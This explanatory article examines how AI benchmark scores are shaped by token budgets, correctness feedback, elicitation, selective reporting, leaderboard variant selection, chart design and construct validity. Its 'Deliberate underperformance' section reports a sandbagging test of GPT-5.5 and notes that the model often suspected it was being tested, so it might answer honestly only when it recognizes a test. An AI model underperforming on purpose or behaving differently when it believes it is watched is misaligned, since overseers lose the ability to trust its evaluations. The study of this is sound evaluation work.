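Submitting additional answers helps a model more when it is told whether each one was correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points to the success rate when the harness told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when the harness only confirmed that the answer was saved. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points.

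Even the gains without feedback were scored generously, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if *any* of its submissions was correct, even if it later submitted a wrong answer. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

Refusals can make a model look incapable of work that it declines to do. A grader will normally score a refusal as a failure, though a determined user might find a way around the refusal. For this reason, OpenAI gave two government testers a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals.

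A test's answer format can hide a difference between models. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test from the company SecureBio, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work. In OpenAI's report on o3, models picked one correct answer from a list, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

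Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached the limit of what it could measure. Format may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. An easier format can also make a model look more capable than it is. The human experts took the harder version, so matching their score on the easier one does not show that a model matches their skill.

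### Why a rising curve gives a lower bound

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

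OpenAI does not specify whether the gain of up to 59% on AISI's cyber ranges, when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, is relative or in percentage points. If a model completed 10 of 32 steps with the smaller budget, a relative gain of 59% would take it to about 16 steps, and a gain of 59 percentage points would take it to about 29. "Up to" also means that other gains were smaller.

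Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the score at that budget is a lower bound. On shorter hacking tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, so the next doubling might bring the rate to roughly 35%. An evaluator cannot call 30% the model's limit, but should not publish 35% as a result either, because the curve has to flatten somewhere. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but by less and less.

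How much a larger budget adds depends on the task and on how large the usual budget already is. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, using a single harness with compaction:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
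| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budget still matters for coding, even though the gains on the two coding benchmarks are small. The usual budgets for these benchmarks are already large, and AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a budget of only 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems.

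How unsuccessful attempts end can suggest whether more tokens would help. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts with feedback ran out of tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A larger token budget would do little for those attempts, but a different harness might help.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. On Terminal-Bench, where each curve covers 430 attempts, two late successes are enough to exceed that threshold. All six models were still improving by this standard at 10 million tokens, but a couple of lucky runs could explain the apparent improvement in any one model.

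A fixed token budget also distorts estimates of time horizons. AISI found that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes 80% of the time. With 50 million, it could complete tasks of about 4 hours at the same rate. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the smaller one also understated progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

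### Safety conclusions from low and middling scores

Developers use "cannot" claims to justify releasing a model without strong safeguards. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs a test of some skill that the danger requires, and a score below which the model would lack that skill. The result then has to satisfy:

**upper confidence limit of the score + allowance for better elicitation < danger threshold**

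Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to about 28%. If better elicitation could add 12 points, as larger budgets did on FrontierMath, the model might reach 40%. The result would then rule out an ability that requires a score of 60%, but not one that requires 35%. The 12-point allowance is a judgment that can't be calculated from sampling error. Even when a model solves no tasks, the upper bound on its success rate accounts only for chance and assumes that the set-up was good enough.

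Stein-Perlman argues that the spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their safety conclusions. His main complaint is that the companies did not explain which scores would have changed those conclusions. He also argues that weak elicitation kept the scores too low.

When OpenAI tested o3 on biology, it judged that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats but had not reached that point. It published four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation. OpenAI did not explain how these results were compatible with its conclusion.

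The results do not prove that o3 was dangerous. A model may need expert knowledge to help a novice make a weapon, but that knowledge may not be enough. A model that fails a test of this knowledge probably lacks the dangerous ability, but the test cannot rule out the ability in a model that passes. OpenAI then needed other evidence, such as a trial of how much the model helps novices.

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example of weak elicitation. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take people 2 to 8 hours. On part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, known as Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed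 by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of infrastructure differences. Stein-Perlman assumes the real cause was weaker elicitation. This is plausible, but the published figures are not enough to distinguish weaker elicitation from differences in scoring. He also describes his examples as cherry-picked. They show that bad elicitation happened at several companies, but they are too few to establish his broader conclusion that models' true abilities are substantially greater than reported.

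No commenter on Stein-Perlman's post claims to be replying for a company. One partly defends Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited practical use. That would justify a high threshold, but a developer would still have to state the threshold and justify it.

Reed and colleagues support the complaint about missing explanations. They checked the biology and chemistry tests in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting standard, and invited the companies to dispute the findings. None of the three reports included full details of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what result would prove its conclusion wrong. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports on 2025 models, and listed elicitation details for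 the biology tests only for Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 addresses some of these criticisms. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. The card gives the token limits that AISI used and notes that performance was still rising at those limits. It also defines a critical hacking ability as planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 fell short of this partly because it did not produce a complete working attack on its own in campaigns lasting several days against real software, which is much better evidence than a low score on a short quiz.

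The card's section on AI research is less convincing. OpenAI sets the threshold at the level of a good mid-career research engineer, but the model it rules out as reaching that level is "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model. GPT-5.5 itself had a median score of 50.5% on 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours to days to fix. A reader can't tell whether that score is above or below the threshold without knowing how a mid-career engineer would do on the same bugs. Better evidence for the rule-out comes from 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team by more than a day. The best of the three models tested solved only 5.8% of these, although the score counts success on a single attempt.

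A claim that a model cannot do something can also become outdated without the release of a new model. No model had solved Cooling Tower, a second AISI cyber range, until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Deliberate underperformance

Better tools and larger budgets do not help if a model is sandbagging. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested GPT-5.5 for this by making it appear that high scores could lead developers to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

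In 52% of those samples, however, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% when Apollo removed the incentive. There was almost no sign of sandbagging in the scores, but a model may answer honestly because it recognizes a sandbagging test. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the model behaves on dangerous-capability tests that it does not recognize as tests of its honesty.

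### Budgets no user would spend

Evaluators can also push elicitation too far and report results that no real user would obtain. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) quotes earlier research on AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to zero on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

Retries help only people who can recognize the right answer. Someone with a hard question from Humanity's Last Exam has no answer key, so they could not get the 25-point gain from correctness feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

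When the user can recognize success, cost is a better guide to a reasonable budget than the number of tokens. For independent attempts:

**expected cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success**

AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and never more than $60, at a limit of 50 million tokens. A $10 attempt with a 5% chance of success costs $200 per success, which is cheap if the task would take an expert 20 hours. At a success rate of one in 100,000, each success would cost $1 million.

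AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several token budgets. This cost falls at first, because a very small budget yields almost no successes, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a claim about ordinary use, but it may be too small to rule out a danger, since a well-funded attacker can spend more. METR describes another possible limit, the highest spending at which the model still does at least as well as a person with the same money.

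The token budget can change which of two models scores higher. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares the small model Qwen3.5-4B before and after training that capped its answers at about 4,000 tokens. The trained version scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both were allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were allowed 64,000. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how many tokens the user will allow.

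Trying several harnesses and reporting the best result introduces a smaller, upward bias. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the best result across harnesses for one of its tests, which is a suitable method for a claim about what a model can do. But if three harnesses were equally good and scores varied between runs as much as Model A's did, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the best of the three scores would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Running the model again in the best-scoring harness and reporting the new score removes this bias.

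### Model B with compaction

Suppose Model A in the invented announcement ran in a harness with compaction, and Model B ran in a bare one. B failed 86 of the 200 tasks. The transcripts show that in 31 of those failures, the context window filled up before B submitted a fix.

Those 31 failures are not evidence that B's code would have been wrong. With more room, B might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 31 tasks, so its score could have been anywhere from 57% to 72.5%. A's 62% is within that range, so a reviewer can see from the transcripts, without rerunning the test, that the models' ranking is uncertain.

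The developer now runs B again with compaction, and B solves 126 tasks, or 63%:

| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 103 | 21 |
| **A failed it** | 23 | 53 |

B now leads by one point, with a 95% interval of −5.5 to 7.5 points, so the results do not show that B is better either.

The developer should also be careful about attributing all of B's six-point gain to compaction. Suppose that, with compaction, B solved 26 tasks it had failed in the bare harness and failed 14 it had solved there. Some of the 14 failures may be bad luck, and others may have occurred because the summary dropped a detail B needed. The interval for the gain would then run from −0.1 to 12.1 points, so one run in each harness is not quite enough to rule out chance. If B varies between runs as much as A does, five runs in each harness would cut the standard error from 3.1 to about 1.7 points,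 enough to confirm a gain of this size.

With the results it has, the developer could write:

Model A solved 124 of 200 coding tasks and Model B solved 126, in one run each using harnesses with compaction. This difference is too small to show which model is better. Without compaction, Model B solved 114.

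## Selective reporting and unequal comparisons

Model A's five runs ranged from 57% to 62%, and Model B scored 57% in a bare harness and 63% with compaction. From these results the developer could announce that A leads by five points or that B leads by six, and every number would be true. Selective reporting means deciding what to publish after seeing the results. The developer in the invented announcement could favor Model A in at least eight ways:

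| Choice | How it could favor Model A |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test both models on ten benchmarks and publish the one with A's largest lead |
| Subset | Report only the 40 older tasks, where A leads by 15 points |
| Run | Publish the best of A's five runs |
| Model variant | Test ten versions of A and release the one with the highest score |
| Prompt or harness | Tune the set-up for A and give B the default |
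| Number of attempts | Give A five tries at each task and B one |
| Rival | Compare A with an older version of B |
| Chart axis | Start the bars at 50%, which makes A's bar 1.7 times as tall as B's |

### How much the best of several runs overstates ability

Suppose a model's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ. The higher of two runs' scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap averages 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, so the higher score is on average 0.56σ above the model's true mean.

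For N runs, let Φ(x) be the chance that one run falls below the point x standard deviations from the mean. All N runs fall below that point with probability Φ(x)ᴺ, which gives the distribution of the best score. Its average is:

**expected best of N runs = mean + σ × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx**

where φ is the normal bell curve. The integral has these values:

| Runs to choose from | Excess of the best run, in standard deviations | Excess for Model A (σ = 2.1 points) |
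|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.7 points |

The best of A's five runs would be expected to exceed their mean by 2.4 points, which is the full difference between the announced 62% and the mean of 59.6%. If B's 57% came from a single run, reporting A's best run raised A's score but not B's. Using A's mean reduces the lead from 5 points to 2.6, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to 7.8. Publishing the best of five runs for A and the worst of five for B would create an average lead of 4.9 points between two equally good models.

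Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If two equally good models are tested on ten independent benchmarks, a given model has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three. A developer that publishes only the three most favorable comparisons can therefore nearly always show its model ahead on all of them.

Choosing among *variants* of a model is different because some variants really are better. If their true abilities have standard deviation τ and the test adds noise with standard deviation σ, then on average:

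**real share of the best variant's lead over the mean = τ² / (τ² + σ²)**

When the spread in the variants' true scores (τ) equals the spread from measurement noise (σ), half of the best-scoring variant's lead is real and the other half disappears on a retest. If the variants are identical, the whole lead disappears.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models on users' votes. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased variants there and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

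For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to LMArena's leaderboard to see what repeated entries could gain. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within normal noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still gets a better rank because of that noise.

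Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it was probably real.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 in its main text. By the table above, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena points out that the researchers chose the spread, so neither figure measures what happened on the Arena.

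LMArena estimates that picking the best variant inflates a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants are about equally good. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would appear about 14 points too high. An 11-point advantage means winning only 51.6% of votes, but it can still move a model up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

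LMArena adds that the inflation fades as users cast fresh votes on the released model. If the score pools old and new votes, then:

**remaining inflation = original inflation × old votes / (old votes + new votes)**

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. If the score also included 3,000 votes from the testing period, 60% of the inflation from selecting the best variant would remain when the label was removed. Discarding those earlier votes would remove all of it.

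LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Users do benefit to the extent that a variant's lead reflects a real difference in quality. But the software developer Simon Willison notes that leaving scores unpublished hides how well a company is doing at building useful models. A company whose 27 variants all score well has given stronger evidence of that ability than one that had a single success after 26 failures.

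Singh and colleagues also argue that access to the Arena's data was unequal, and estimate that developers of closed models received 61.4% of it. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not measure the gain on the live leaderboard. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

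### Four coding scores in one week

In early September 2026, four companies published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) traced the sources of the comparison tables and found that the scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

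Meta ran its own model and took its rivals' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Google took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, Anthropic's announcement and other developers' reports. Several of the rival scores in OpenAI's table match Anthropic's exactly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, OpenAI's table repeats four of Anthropic's comparison figures and adds one from Google. Marie considers this strong evidence that OpenAI copied the scores rather than running the models itself.

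According to the developer site Tenten, the public DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and gives uncertainty ranges from repeated runs. Meta used the same harness to test Muse Spark 1.3 but published no uncertainty range, and the model was not on the leaderboard on September 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard that day, both at 74%. Meta could therefore say that its own run had scored higher than any model on the leaderboard, but it could not cite the leaderboard as confirmation of a win.

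Muse Spark led GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points. If results on DeepSWE vary as much as those in the invented announcement, a paired test would need about 9,600 tasks to detect a lead that small with 80% power.

Differences between set-ups can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Anthropic's own July table gave Opus 5 a DeepSWE score of 68.8%. The model later scored about five points higher on the public leaderboard.

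Marie found that Anthropic and Google list Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use computer software, while Meta lists it at 68.3%. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ (2026), so Astra is ahead of Opus 5 by Meta's figure but behind it by Anthropic's and Google's. OpenAI may have had other evidence for calling Astra "the world's best computer use model", but these scores do not settle the claim.

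Two tables can rank models in the same order but show leads of different sizes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Marie found that Opus 5 scored 26.9% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 19.6% in Anthropic's table, and 50.3% to 46.7% in Meta's. Opus's success rate is 37% higher than Sol's by Anthropic's figures and 8% higher by Meta's.

Reusing a published score is often reasonable. Marie prefers it to testing a rival in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned set-up, provided the source is clear and the test conditions are the same. The comparison becomes unfair when a new model is tested with the latest harness and careful tuning, but the scores for its rivals come from older or lower-effort tests.

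A developer can reduce the risk of an unfair comparison by resolving doubts in its rivals' favor. In Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, the company says it gave each rival the better of its self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction. It also says it ran all models at their highest reasoning effort, but that setting may not give every model its best score. In Vals.ai tests described by The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 89.8% on a programming benchmark at "high" effort and 88.4% at the more expensive "max" setting.

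### Which rival and which denominator

Even when a test is fair, a developer can make its model look better by choosing a weaker competitor for comparison. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* reports that in 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results.

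OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other models in the comparison were tested without one. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

The highest score on a new test can also depend on which models the testers had time to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, but Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more expensive model, had no result. Opus 5's score came from a single effort setting because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

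GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same test in September. The Next Web (2026) compared this with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a gain of 92 points. The gain over Opus 5 is 70 points. Both gains are very large, but only the comparison with Sol measures OpenAI's progress since its previous model.

Forecasting results from 2026 support three different headlines. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

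AI won the contest, was level with a team of professionals, and had closed a wide gap within about a year. The Cup shows that the best AI entries can beat a mixed field. How surprising it is that AI took the top two places depends partly on how many entries were AI systems. In a large field of equally good entrants, AI would take both places about one time in four if it made up half the field, and one time in a hundred if it made up a tenth. The team comparison is better evidence of how the best bots compare with professionals as a group.

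A headline can also change with the denominator used to calculate a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the individual designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. The method looks dependable when success is counted by target, but mostly unsuccessful when it is counted by design.

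The two figures are compatible because a laboratory can test many designs for each target. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one success about 90% of the time. The results per target are more useful to a laboratory that needs one working protein and can run many tests, while the results per design are more useful to one that can run only a few. Specialized biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so they share the credit for both results.

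Price comparisons can mislead when they ignore how many tokens each model uses. Anthropic says that Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 "at half the price", which is true of the price per token. But Opus 5 uses more tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) puts the customer's saving per task at only 26%.

### Charts that mislead

A chart can misrepresent a result even when its numbers are correct. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* describes a bar chart from the GPT-5 launch in which GPT-5's bar, labeled 52.8%, was taller than the bar for its predecessor o3, labeled 69.1%.

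Bar charts exaggerate differences when the axis starts above zero. In the invented announcement, A's bar at 62% is 9% taller than the bar at 57% if the axis starts at zero, and 71% taller if it starts at 50%.

A chart can also exaggerate a new model's weaknesses. After Claude Opus 5 launched in July 2026, the blogger thezvi discussed a graph in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that showed the model's FrontierCode score falling at higher effort settings. The graph's scale made the drop look larger than it was.

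The fall was real and came from the grading rule. FrontierCode's developer Cheng-Yuan Lee explained that the benchmark penalizes unnecessary changes to the code. In one example cited by The Decoder, Opus 5 changed a single character at low effort, but at a higher setting it also rewrote 34 surrounding lines. Two days after the launch, Anthropic had listed no corrections to the charts in its announcement.

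On June 30, 2026, Anthropic replaced a chart that plotted Claude Sonnet 5's scores on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp against cost. Anthropic explained in a note that the original chart had used a simpler method than usual and understated Sonnet 5's performance. The new chart followed the system card's method, with a budget of 10 million tokens, compaction and a way for the model to call tools from code. On the corrected figures, Sonnet 5 was roughly level with the more expensive Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

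Schmalbach, in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, objects that Anthropic removed the old chart instead of publishing both with their data. He notes that the cost axis also grew from about $10 to $50, leaving room for more expensive and better results. The match with the system card makes Anthropic's explanation credible. Still, developers have more reason to look for mistakes in a disappointing chart than in a flattering one, and correcting only the disappointing ones would make their published results too favorable overall.

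### A correction in both directions

Reporting one run of one model can also *understate* what users can achieve, because users can switch models and try again. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gain without inflating it by selecting the best results. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and collected ten answers per question from each model.

The simplest method exaggerates the gain because it finds the model with the most correct answers to each question and treats that model's success rate as achievable. Suppose 21 models each answered a question ten times, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The luckiest model would get about 79% right on average, and the method would count that rate as achievable even though no choice of model could beat 50%. Fowler and colleagues found that this method inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. They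 corrected for this by estimating how the inflation shrinks as the number of answers grows, and by fitting a statistical model of question difficulty and model skill.

After the correction, choosing the best model for each question still removed an average of 54% of the errors made by each benchmark's top model. Allowing several attempts as well and keeping the best answer raised this to 82%, so the upward correction was larger than the downward one.

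These percentages are averages of reductions in error, so they can look large even when accuracy rises only slightly. On one Python benchmark, accuracy rose just 2.1 points, from 97.4% to 99.5%, but this removed about 80% of the errors. Across all 16 benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cut the average error rate by 36%. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", suggests a much larger effect.

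The gains are also upper limits. The 54% figure assumes the user always knows which model is best for a question, and the 82% figure assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells software for routing questions between models.

### Intent and effect

A developer can inflate a score without being dishonest. Suppose it reruns Model A whenever the score falls below the model's usual average, sincerely believing that something went wrong, and publishes the second score instead. The published score will be too high by 0.4 standard deviations on average, or 0.8 points for Model A. Chan also cautions that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, partly because companies update their models without announcing it and rivals then compare against outdated scores.

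A developer's choice of analysis can also make a model look less capable. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological weapon. It treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a stricter threshold for significance to correct for this, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that their combined effect was significant.

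Readers can rarely establish a developer's motive, but they can ask how many results it had to choose from. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a published result that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for its predecessor, but gave no scores for rival companies' models and no details of the tasks.

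Reporting a model's best result is legitimate when the claim is about the most it can achieve. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding this upper limit requires best-case performance, including human help with obstacles such as website access checks. A proof is still valid if the model finds it on the tenth attempt, but the best of ten benchmark scores may be higher than the rest because of luck.

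### When to tune the harness to each model

The right harness for a comparison depends on the claim. A company choosing between two coding products wants to know how each performs in the set-up it would use. In that case, tuning each harness to its model is legitimate, and running both models in the same harness could be unfair, since a harness can help one model and hurt another, as Liu and Han found. The result describes each model together with its harness, so the claim should name both the model and the harness.

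When a claim is about the models themselves, testing both in the same harness removes one difference between the tests, but that harness may still suit one model better. Running both models in several harnesses shows whether their ranking depends on the harness.

Tuning is fair if the developer gives every model similar engineering effort and the same limits on time or money. The developer should also tune on tasks separate from the test tasks, because picking the best of ten equally good set-ups on the 200 test tasks would add about 3.2 points to A's score by luck alone. A single run of B would not have this advantage.

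## Conclusions that go beyond what was tested

A developer can test two models on sound tasks in equally good harnesses, publish every result, and still draw a wrong conclusion. The scores measure performance on particular tasks, graded in a particular way. Developers and journalists often use them to make claims about a broad ability, human experts or the pace of progress, and each of these claims requires further evidence.

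### From a test to an ability

Researchers can't measure an ability such as reasoning directly, so they choose tasks that should require it and use the score as a stand-in. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its score is evidence about the ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a benchmark that uses school word problems to measure mathematical reasoning and gives credit for the exact answer. A model can get a problem wrong because it misread the story or made an arithmetic error, so the score mixes several skills. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

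Researchers can check validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses both checks with a latent factor model, which treats each score as partly due to an unseen ability and partly due to quirks of the test. If λ is the correlation between a test and the ability behind it, and φ is the correlation between the two abilities, then:

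**correlation between two tests = λ₁ × λ₂ × φ**

If two coding tests each correlate 0.9 with the same coding ability, their scores should correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). Suppose history knowledge correlates 0.5 with coding ability, and a history quiz correlates 0.9 with history knowledge. The quiz should then correlate with either coding test at only about 0.41. If it also correlates at 0.81, the coding tests may be measuring little more than how advanced a model is overall. This check needs results from many models, so a developer cannot run it on models A and B alone.

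Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks. Applied to the 200 tasks in the invented announcement, they would ask the developer to do the following:

| Recommendation | For the 200 coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | List the parts of software engineering that the tasks cover and those they leave out |
| Measure only that ability | Check whether a strict answer format costs a model points |
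| Choose representative tasks | Sample from the whole range of engineering work, not just from bugs that are easy to collect |
| Acknowledge reused material | Explain any changes to tasks from an older benchmark and compare scores on both versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks private and look for their sources in common training data |
| Compare models statistically | Justify the number of tasks and publish the uncertainty of each score |
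| Analyse the errors | Read the failures to see whether weak programming caused them |
| Justify the validity | Explain why passing these tests should predict good engineering |

The choice of tasks can mislead even when every task is sound. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, give the example of AIME, a math contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published only on their own sites.

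### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR published a direct check of what a coding score means in practice. SWE-bench Verified grades code only by running the project's tests, but in a real project a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed the other 31. METR included the failed changes to check whether the tests rejected good work, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

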